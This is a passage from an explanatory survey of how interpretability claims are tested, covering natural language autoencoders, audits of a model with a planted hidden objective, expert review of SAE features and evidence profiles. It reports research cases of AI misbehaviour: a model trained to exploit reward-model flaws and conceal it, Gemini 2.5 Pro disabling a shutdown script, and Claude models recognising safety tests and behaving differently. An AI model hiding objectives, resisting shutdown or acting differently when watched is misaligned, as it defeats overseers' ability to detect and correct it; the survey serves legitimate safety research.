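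By this argument, failure on CHIVE need not mean failure everywhere, but that is not evidence that the tools work in the harder cases. Researchers need the tools there because they have no other easy way to find the answer, which also makes the tools hard to check. According to the summary, claims about a model's beliefs also often contain an implicit prediction about its behavior. For example, if a tool indicates that a model regarded getting around its permissions as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have held back. The summary's advice is to treat such causal claims as only suggestive when they rest on activation-reading tools.

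### Natural language autoencoders

The NLA is the newest tool in the CHIVE study. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖², so the verbalizer earns a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction.

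The verbalizer initially produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

As with an SAE, nothing in the training objective requires the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code that looks like English. To check, the researchers reordered the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

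The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it tended to complete with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" in the description. They turned both versions back into vectors and steered the model with the difference between them.

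With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on the smaller Haiku 3.5.

Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the steering may only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and when a user asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This made odd answers more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. The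 result is better evidence that the description captured something that influenced the answer. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

NLA descriptions also contain invented details. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives an example in which a description of the rabbit couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims did not fall as training continued.

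Anyone can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking that way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer a plausible thought that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to indirectly test the claim that the model suspected it was being evaluated. They changed conditions that should make this suspicion stronger or weaker and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed accordingly.

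The NLA's detections mostly followed the expected pattern. It flagged suspicion of being tested in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. But on a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model stated it. The measure can therefore help compare two sets of transcripts, but it does not show how often a model suspects a test.

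### Auditing a model with a planted flaw

Researchers can create a known answer by deliberately training a flaw into a model, then asking people who don't know the flaw to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. The three teams with access to the training data found the objective.

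Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents as the auditors and a modified version of Haiku 3.5 as the target. The target's training texts included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 flaws in these programs, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Fraser-Taliente's team then trained the target to exploit 47 of the flaws and hide that it was doing so. An auditor won if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models.

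According to Anthropic, auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA helped, but auditors who had it still failed in most attempts. SAEs did not help reliably. They had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected those habits.

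The NLA's advantage depended on what else the auditor could use. When auditors could search the early training texts, which contained the invented documents, they often typed "reward model" and found the answer almost immediately, so an NLA added nothing. It also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found.

The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the underlying idea. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read. The scoring may also have favoured the NLA, because the researchers had extended the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals after finding that the earlier rules undervalued it.

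Researchers can score an auditor on whether it finds a planted flaw, but planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves traces unrelated to the current prompt. For example, researchers can train a model to keep a secret word, then find the word by looking for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the conversation. In most CHIVE cases, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, so there is no such concept to find. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

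The Haiku model's training data also included documents that named its flaw and described it as a single phenomenon. A flaw that arises by accident may have no name in the training data, so the verbalizer might be unable to describe it. Results can also depend on how the flaw was planted, so success on one model with a planted flaw is limited evidence about others.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

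An interpretability tool may help and still be worse than a simpler alternative. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, object that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another. To support a claim that steering with an SAE feature improves refusals, they want to see the steering compared with a well-written prompt and with a small amount of fine-tuning (further training on examples). They cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often changed language models' behaviour more successfully than interpretability methods did.

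Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report similarly disappointing results at Google DeepMind. They expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. SAEs also worked poorly for removing knowledge from models. The group still considers SAEs useful for finding things nobody was looking for, but thinks researchers who already know what they want to study do better to collect examples of it and use a simpler method.

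Sometimes researchers do not need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

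Working with activations did help in another case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers steered it away from this recognition, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Making the tests realistic enough to avoid recognition would have been difficult. However, SAE features did no better than the most effective method, a steering vector computed from a single pair of prompts.

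Defenders of NLAs value them mainly for suggesting explanations that researchers can then test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this using four published cases in which an NLA had pointed to the cause of a model's behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without naming the cause, and asked for five guesses. For every case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. In one case, the published cause was a memorised wrong answer to a maths problem, and Opus 4.1 gave it as its first guess in all ten attempts.

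The comparison covers only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced what they mentioned. A list of guesses also does not show which guess is right. But the comparison weakens the claim that researchers needed an NLA to think of these causes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise accept that a linear probe, or asking the model, might detect a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. They prefer the NLA to asking because a deceptive model could lie.

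### The argument over practical use

Nanda and colleagues want researchers to judge their progress by objective tasks, such as finding a planted goal or predicting which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs and measured success by how well the SAEs reconstructed activations. They say they learned little from this about whether SAEs were useful, because nobody knew what a given reconstruction error meant in practice, and that they learned much more from tests on real tasks.

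Orgad and colleagues extend the standard beyond safety. They call a finding actionable if it leads someone to make a decision outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made. They rate work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well it shows that the action helps. A paper that says its results "could inform safety research" rates low on both.

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answers Nanda and colleagues with the story of Galileo's telescope. In 1600 Venetian glassmakers were producing lenses for spectacles, which were plainly useful. Galileo later used such lenses to build a telescope, which the Venetian senate valued for spotting distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks that AI offers a similar opportunity to learn what thinking is, and that researchers should take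 it even if they can't foresee an application.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly objects that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, especially before they had thought of them. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from modest improvements. Historical examples cannot settle this, since people remember the curious researchers who succeeded and forget the others. Galileo's curiosity also had an aim. A reader of Bau's essay pointed out that Galileo was already interested in whether the Earth moves around the Sun, and Bau revised the text to say so.

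The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Orgad and colleagues say they do not disagree with Bau, and that exploratory work need not produce useful results immediately. Nanda and colleagues also accept research driven by curiosity, but recommend setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that tests what the researchers think they have found. The two sides differ mainly on when to apply the test. Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, told Nanda and colleagues that objective tasks are useful as a final check but not much help during the research. His team started steering Sonnet 4.5 to see what would happen.

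The choice of task can also produce misleading results. Nanda and colleagues describe an imaginary lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss a model that deceives more carefully. A true finding may also fail to improve predictions, either because the transcript already contains the same information or because nobody has yet found a task where the finding helps.

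Practical usefulness is therefore too lenient a test of a claim about what a feature means, because a useful feature can be mislabeled. It is also too strict, because a correct label may not improve anyone's detector. Anyone with a good telescope could confirm that the moons Galileo reported were there, even though they were of no use to the Venetian navy.

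## What review by domain experts can and cannot establish

Some networks process material that only specialists can interpret. A feature in a network trained on microscope images may fire on particular cells in cancer tissue, and an engineer usually can't tell what the examples have in common. Researchers therefore show the examples to a pathologist, who describes what they share or judges a label someone else wrote.

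These reviews are often informal. Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *CytoSAE*, trained an SAE on images of blood cells and showed 50 of its features to one specialist with about 15 years' experience. They report that the specialist confirmed the features captured relevant cell shapes, but they don't report how many of the 50 passed. They also picked the features that differed most between two subtypes of leukaemia and asked which showed a recognisable sign of the disease. For one subtype 32 of 50 features did, and for the other 10 of 50. The paper gives no comparison, so readers cannot tell how many features chosen at random would have passed the same review.

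### How to design the review

Random sampling stops researchers from choosing their favourite features, but the result applies only to the pool they sampled from. Dasdelen and colleagues sorted the features with high average activations into ten clusters and drew five features at random from each cluster. That pool held about 2,900 of the dictionary's 49,152 features, so even a perfect score would leave the other 94 per cent untested.

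Raters should see examples from the whole range of firing strengths, because the strongest alone can mislead, along with examples where the feature doesn't fire. Real images may still not be enough. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, note that tissue images are complex and that the differences that matter for diagnosis are often subtle. They trained an image generator to redraw a piece of tissue while they strengthened one feature. With a "lymphocyte" feature, the redrawn tissue contained more and more lymphocytes, a type of immune cell. Such a series helps separate one feature from everything else in the picture, but the pathologist is then partly judging the generator, which may add whatever usually accompanies lymphocytes in real tissue.

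Raters should also not know which examples come from the SAE. In *Similar Image Search for Histopathology* (2019), three pathologists rated results from a search engine for tissue images, mixed with random images, without knowing which were which. In a review of features, random images are easy decoys. The top examples for a randomly chosen direction are a harder decoy, since annotators found patterns in most such sets for BERT. If pathologists accept 80 per cent of the real features and 60 per cent of these harder decoys, most of the acceptances are weak evidence about the SAE.

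The order of the questions also matters, because a rater who reads a proposed label first may look for ways to make it fit. In *iSight* (2026), a study of an AI system that interprets stained tissue, eight pathologists recorded their own reading of each image before they saw the system's. The researchers could then count how often pathologists who had disagreed with the system changed their answers. Reviewers of features can also write their own description before they see the label. Experts can also write down in advance what an explanation should contain. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of seven tasks this way, using reference descriptions curated by pathologists.

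### Measuring agreement between raters

With several raters, researchers can check whether a verdict depends on who gave it. *iSight* compared every pair of pathologists on every image and reported the share of pairs that agreed. This measure is easy to understand, but two raters who accept almost everything will agree most of the time even if they choose what to reject at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

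κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Suppose two pathologists each judge whether 100 features have one meaning or several (the numbers are invented):

| | B: one meaning | B: several | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
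| A: one meaning | 78 | 7 | 85 |
| A: several | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 78 + 8 = 86 features, so pₒ is 0.86. Each answers "one meaning" 85 per cent of the time, so chance alone would give

pₑ = 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

and κ = (0.86 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.45. If each pathologist had split the features evenly and they had still agreed on 86, pₑ would be 0.5 and κ would be 0.72. Because the same raw agreement can give such different values, researchers should publish the whole table along with kappa. For more than two raters, they can use a related measure, Fleiss' kappa.

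A high kappa on this question doesn't show that the raters have the same meaning in mind. One may be thinking of inflammation and the other of the glands it surrounds, so researchers also need to compare the raters' written descriptions. Kappa doesn't reveal a mistake that both raters learned in training either. A low kappa may reflect a dispute within the field. In Gleason grading, pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) note in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* that experts often disagree near the boundary between neighbouring grades. A feature that fires on borderline tissue could divide the raters even if it has a single meaning.

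### Why pathologists and software disagreed

In *Histoscope*, Hossain, Bell and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on the output of UNI, a network for tissue images, using images of the colon and rectum. The SAE has 49,152 features, of which 250 are active for each image patch, according to its documentation (mnhcorp, *Histoscope UNI/SPIDER TopK SAE*). In a blinded review, two pathologists looked at a panel of images for each sampled feature and judged 82 per cent of the panels to be monosemantic.

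The Histoscope software had already sorted features by how selectively they fire on one diagnostic class. For each class, it calculates the area under a curve that plots precision against sensitivity as the firing threshold changes. These are the results for the two groups of features:

| Software's verdict | Pathologists: one meaning | Pathologists: several |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | 50 | 0 |
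| Several meanings | 32 | 6 |

The pathologists overruled the software on 32 of the 38 features it had marked as mixed. According to Hossain and colleagues, this was mostly because these features captured a form of tissue that occurs in several diagnostic classes. For example, a feature that fires on dense groups of immune cells could be active in both tumours and inflamed healthy tissue. The software would mark it as mixed because it fires on several classes, but a pathologist would see the same pattern of cells in every image.

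Agreement between the software and the pathologists, calculated from this table, is low (kappa = 0.18). Both may be right, because they defined "a single meaning" differently. The software's kind of selectivity is necessary in a detector for one diagnosis, but it is a poor measure of whether a feature has a clear meaning.

The overall figure of 82 per cent is harder to interpret, because the pathologists accepted 93 per cent of the 88 panels in the table. The overall figure must therefore include other panels or count the judgements differently. Decoys are also important when the acceptance rate is this high, because a generous rater would produce the same result. The published SAE files do not include the pathologists' individual answers, so outsiders cannot use them to calculate how well the two agreed.

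### Doctors predicting when a feature fires

Experts can also replace the machine judge in a prediction test, where their answers can be marked right or wrong. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) did this in *Explanations that Transfer* with a medical search system, which turns each question and passage into a list of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers best match the question's. They trained SAEs on these numbers and had a language model label the features.

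Five clinicians each read a feature's label and a passage, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes") whether the feature would fire. The test used 30 features and 30 passages, with the feature firing on half of them. The average of the five ratings had an AUROC of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.81 with the actual firing. It classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. In the other three, the feature fired when the clinicians expected it not to.

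These results are good, but they come from a favourable selection of features. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 at random from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, and their main SAE has 3,072 features. A language model doing the same task on a broader set of features reached an average correlation of only 0.44. The gap between 0.44 and 0.81 therefore doesn't show that doctors are better judges, especially as averaging five people's ratings removes some of their individual errors. The task was also easier because a feature counted as firing on a passage only if it was among the 20 strongest there, although up to 64 could be active.

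The sample is also only 30 passages, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share classified correctly runs from about 74 to 97 per cent. Bouchacourt and Brison work for Doctolib, and they acknowledge that the clinicians work with the company and that the review is small in scale.

Medical knowledge can matter in such a test. For example, one feature labeled "kidney stones" fires on a passage that uses only the medical term, urolithiasis. But the study did not compare the clinicians with lay readers, so it can't show how much their training contributed.

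### Comparing features with a biological database

Gene activity is harder to review than text or images, because thousands of measurements have no obvious meaning even to a biologist. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, studied two networks, scGPT and scVI, trained on measurements of which genes are active in single cells. They used the following procedure to find out what each SAE feature responds to:

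1. Take the ten cells on which the feature fires most strongly.
2. For each one, find the three most similar cells on which the feature is silent.
3. Replace the activity of one gene at a time with its value in a silent cell, and measure how much the feature weakens.
4. Average the results and rank the genes by their effect.

An immunologist then reviewed 20 features and 20 plain neurons from each network without knowing which were which, and found the features easier to interpret in both networks. The neurons served as a comparison group, which the review of blood-cell features lacked.

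Claye and colleagues also compared the ranked genes with the Gene Ontology, a curated database that lists the genes involved in biological processes. A standard program tests whether the genes for a process are concentrated near the top of a feature's list. For one feature, the immunologist wrote "terminal differentiation of keratinized squamous epithelia", meaning the last stage in the development of cells like those on the skin's surface, and the database match was "skin development". For another feature, the immunologist named a type of immune cell, and the database match was a signalling process. Both descriptions could be right, since a process can be typical of a cell type.

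Choosing the best match from a long list makes chance matches likely. The study counts a match as weak if its p-value is below 0.005 and as strong if it is below 0.00005. If a database held 1,000 unrelated processes and nobody corrected for the number of tests, a feature with no biological meaning would still get about five weak matches on average, but only about one such feature in 20 would get a strong match. The comparison with neurons is more informative than either threshold, because the neurons went through the same procedure and matched known processes less well.

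Nearly half of the SAE features had no interpretation from either the immunologist or the database. Claye and colleagues suggest that biologists may not yet know enough to explain some of them. This is possible, but the same could be said of a feature that is only noise, so an unexplained feature needs other evidence that it is meaningful.

If an unexplained feature appears again in different data, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run or a peculiarity of one group of patients. Claye and colleagues trained separate SAEs on two collections of immune cells, one with about 592,000 cells and the other with about 330,000, and matched their features. Some pairs were very similar, with cosine similarities of up to 0.95. In one pair, the two lists of the ten most important genes had none in common, but both included genes from the metallothionein family, which help cells deal with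 metals. Researchers can also check that the feature doesn't appear when they repeat the analysis on a network with random weights.

But a feature can recur without being biologically interesting. Kim and colleagues found a feature for tissue folds, which come from preparing the slide and could appear in any collection. To rule out such cases, researchers can check whether the feature is linked to a measurement that wasn't used to find it. Kim and colleagues compared their features with gene activity measured in tissue, and they report that a cell shape called hobnailing is associated with mutations in the gene EGFR in one type of lung cancer. A feature that fails all these checks may still be real, for instance if it represents a rare cell type found in only one collection, but researchers would need more data to justify calling it a discovery.

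### When the model knows more than the expert

Experts can recognise only the ideas their field already has, and a strong model may use others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. The deeper layers may rely on ideas that chess players have no words for, or they may store the familiar ones in a form harder to read.

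Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether experts could learn an unfamiliar concept instead of asking whether they recognised it. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself. Before it moves, it examines many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations z⁺ₜ at each step t of the continuation it preferred with the activations z⁻ₜ in a worse one. They then looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

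v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Such a vector measures something that is at least as strong in AlphaZero's preferred line as in the alternative at every step. The researchers also reversed this inequality to search for things AlphaZero avoids. Other positions that satisfy the same condition serve as examples of the concept.

Schut and colleagues then discarded most of the vectors in two stages. They first tested whether each concept could be taught, using an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. They trained this earlier version on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped significantly less. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts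 because patterns from human games could reproduce them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied the surviving concepts. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new ones based on the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

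| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this pattern and average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, instead of seven.

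The larger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, although the AI student had one. They may have improved because they got used to the puzzles, or because the solutions taught them to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility but think it is less likely with top players, who routinely look for hidden ideas. They also mention the small sample and differences in difficulty between puzzles, and call the study a proof of concept. A better test would have the same players study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, or test them on concepts they had not studied. The missing control is easy to overlook, and Bau Lab's *Week 10* course notes on interpretability describe the experiment as a controlled study.

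Even with a control, the test would not show how to describe the concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it to a different square first, provoking a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. One player's score on this concept rose from zero of four puzzles to two of four. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, but admit that it is unclear exactly what the examples have in common. If the players did learn it, the examples share something that a person can learn and apply, even though nobody has put it into words.

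### A shared meaning and a cause

Experts who review a feature judge its examples, and those examples can share a meaning that the model doesn't use. Zafeiriou and colleagues tested for this in their work on Gleason grading. They adjusted an SAE to match outlines that panels of three pathologists had drawn on tissue images, and used this to name 69 of its 2,048 features after six forms of prostate cancer tissue. A separate network graded the cancer using all 2,048 features. When they ablated the features named for a Gleason pattern, the network's predictions of that pattern fell by 49 to 98 per cent. Each of these ablations had a larger effect than any of 20 ablations of random unnamed features matched in number and activity.

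Only the ablation shows that the grading network depends on these features. The pathologists finished their outlines before the network graded anything, and the 69 names would have been the same even if the network had used none of the features. A network can also depend on a feature that an expert recognises but dismisses as irrelevant. For example, it might diagnose cancer from a fold in the tissue, which no pathologist would do. Kim and colleagues look for such errors by changing one feature at a time and measuring how the network's prediction changes.

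## Combining different kinds of evidence into a verdict

A feature can pass some of these tests and fail others. Pathologists may recognise it even though it doesn't affect the network's output, or ablating it may change the output even though its label is a poor predictor of when it fires. To reach a verdict, a researcher has to know which wrong explanations each test would expose and which of those explanations matter for the claim.

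### The curve detectors

InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, contains a family of neurons that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Zoom In* (2020), described as curve detectors, each for curves at a particular angle. They gave seven arguments, and each one counts against a different rival explanation:

| Evidence | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| When researchers adjust an image's pixels to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, curves appear | It responds to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs |
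| The photographs on which it fires most strongly contain curves at the expected angle | It responds to curves only in artificial images |
| It fires on drawn curves against various backgrounds, but not strongly on straight lines or sharp corners | It responds to a texture, an object or any edge |
| When researchers rotate a photograph, it falls silent and the neuron for the next angle starts firing | The neurons in the family detect unrelated things |
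| The weights leading into it form a recognisable method for detecting curves | The match with curves is an accident of the images tested |
| Later neurons that use it detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes | The network ignores it |
| Neurons whose weights researchers set by hand, following the same method, behave much like the originals | The account of the method sounds right but would not work |

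The arguments make up for one another's weaknesses. Images produced by adjusting pixels look unlike any photograph, so the neuron might do something else in ordinary use. Photographs show how it responds there, but a photographed wheel has spokes and rubber as well as curves, so drawn curves are needed too. None of this shows that the network uses the neuron, so its connections to later neurons also matter.

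Olah and colleagues accepted that the neurons might occasionally fire on something else. They found no second cause in the weights, but many of the smaller weights remained unexplained.

Few labels can get this much support. A researcher can draw a curve on a blank background and rotate it by ten degrees, but there is no equally clean example of deception, and no obvious way to vary it while keeping everything else fixed.

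### How much each test adds

Several passes are worth more than one only if the tests don't share the same mistakes. Suppose that one label in five is right, so the odds in favour of any given label are 1 to 4. A right label passes a certain test 90 per cent of the time, and a wrong one 45 per cent. (The numbers are invented.) After a pass, the odds become

odds before × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong) = 1/4 × 0.90/0.45 = 1/2

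which is a probability of one in three. Passing three such tests raises the odds to 1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, or a probability of two in three, if the tests err independently. But if all three rely on the same top examples, a wrong label that passes one may pass them all. Three passes would then still leave the probability at one in three.

A failure counts for more than a pass in this example, because it multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18. Failing a fourth independent test would lower the probability from 67 to 27 per cent. Researchers rarely know these rates for real tests, so they cannot calculate an exact verdict, but the example shows how misleading it can be to leave out a failed test.

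Tests can also disagree when neither has made a mistake. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, studied explanations that pick out the parts of an input responsible for a model's answer. Two of the measures they compare are

sufficiency = s(whole input) − s(selected parts only)

comprehensiveness = s(whole input) − s(input without the selected parts)

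where s is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

For example, imagine a model that refuses a loan to anyone who has both a short credit history and a missed payment, or both high debt and a low income. An applicant has all four problems. These are the scores for two possible explanations of the refusal:

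| Explanation | Sufficiency (0 is best) | Comprehensiveness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Short history and missed payment | 0 | 0 |
| Short history and high debt | 1 | 1 |

The short history and the missed payment are enough for the model to refuse the loan, but without them it would still refuse because of the debt and income. The short history and the high debt are not enough together, but without them neither pair is complete and the applicant gets the loan. Each explanation is perfect on one measure and as bad as possible on the other, so averaging the measures would give them the same score and hide the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone who chooses a measure must justify it by what people will take the explanation to claim and how they will use it.

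### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Some researchers have proposed general standards that any claim should meet. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Morcos and Leavitt criticised the field for relying too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and asked for hypotheses that an experiment could refute. One of their examples was heat maps meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on. Some of these maps looked almost the same after researchers randomised the network's weights.

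Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set three requirements for interpretability claims. A claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on inputs unlike those they started with. It must also be predictive, meaning that it specifies how the model will behave in conditions nobody has tried yet.

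They illustrate the requirements with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must choose between a masculine and a feminine form. In their imaginary training texts, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One neuron makes the model write the masculine "el". It could be a "doctor" neuron, in which case the model is inferring sex from profession, or a "male" neuron, in which case the model is only marking a sex given in the text.

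The labels "doctor" and "male" are both falsifiable, and both will fit every time someone repeats the analysis on similar texts. A sentence about a female doctor can distinguish them, because a "doctor" neuron should fire on it and a "male" neuron should not. A researcher needs such a sentence to tell whether the neuron is evidence of bias.

Lee and colleagues then rate four families of methods:

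| | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models base their predictions on concepts that experts chose, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. Researchers use attention methods to examine which tokens a model draws information from. No family of methods meets all three requirements. Lee and colleagues object to SAEs partly because of the steering problems described earlier: side effects, inconsistent results, and several features with the same effect.

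The table summarizes opinion, since the paper gives no rule for awarding the marks. Whole families of methods are also too broad to judge this way. Some types of SAE reproduce their features across training runs far better than others, and a probe can be perfectly reproducible yet detect information that the model never uses. The requirements are more useful when researchers apply them to one claim at a time.

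### Profiles in place of a yes or no

Another approach is to publish an evidence profile, which lists the result of each kind of test, and to word the claim to match those results. The *Case Study* of SAE features on Mechanistic Validity, a website about standards of evidence in interpretability, grades the features on 27 criteria. These criteria come from the philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability. The pharmacological criteria, for example, include whether a larger dose has a larger effect and whether the treatment has side effects.

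Typical SAE features pass only one of the 27 criteria outright, the requirement that researchers state what kind of claim they are making. The overall verdict for most features is "proposed", and the best features come close to "causally suggestive". Many features may still be real, according to the case study. Six criteria are marked "not tested", including whether a "deception" feature stays inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases. A yes-or-no verdict would not distinguish tests that a feature failed from tests that nobody ran.

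Some of the entries are too pessimistic in light of newer work. For instance, several of the studies described earlier systematically measured how well whole dictionaries agree across seeds, which nobody had done according to the case study. A profile therefore needs a date, and it is more informative when it describes one feature than when it describes SAE features in general.

For the invented "deception" feature from earlier sections, a profile might look like this:

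| Question | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Does it fire where the label fits? | Precision 80%, sensitivity 40% | Partly |
| Does ablating it reduce deception? | Falls from 60% to 15%; random edit of equal size, 50% | Yes |
| Does the effect depend on the label? | Feature fitted to shuffled labels cuts deception to 30% | Partly |
| Does ablation leave fiction and secret-keeping alone? | None | Not tested |
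| Does the feature reappear with a new seed? | None | Not tested |

This evidence supports the claims that ablating the feature makes the model deceive less on these prompts, and that some of the effect depends on the difference between deceptive and honest text. It does not support the claim that the feature represents deception. Someone who wants to ablate the feature in a product should test it on fiction next, and someone who claims that the feature belongs to the model and not just to one SAE should train more SAEs. Readers of the profile have to set such priorities themselves, and they may pick out the rows that suit them.

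### What a single meaning consists in

Many claims about features include the claim that the feature is monosemantic. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, finds five criteria for this in current research:

- The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in words fits its behaviour.
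- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

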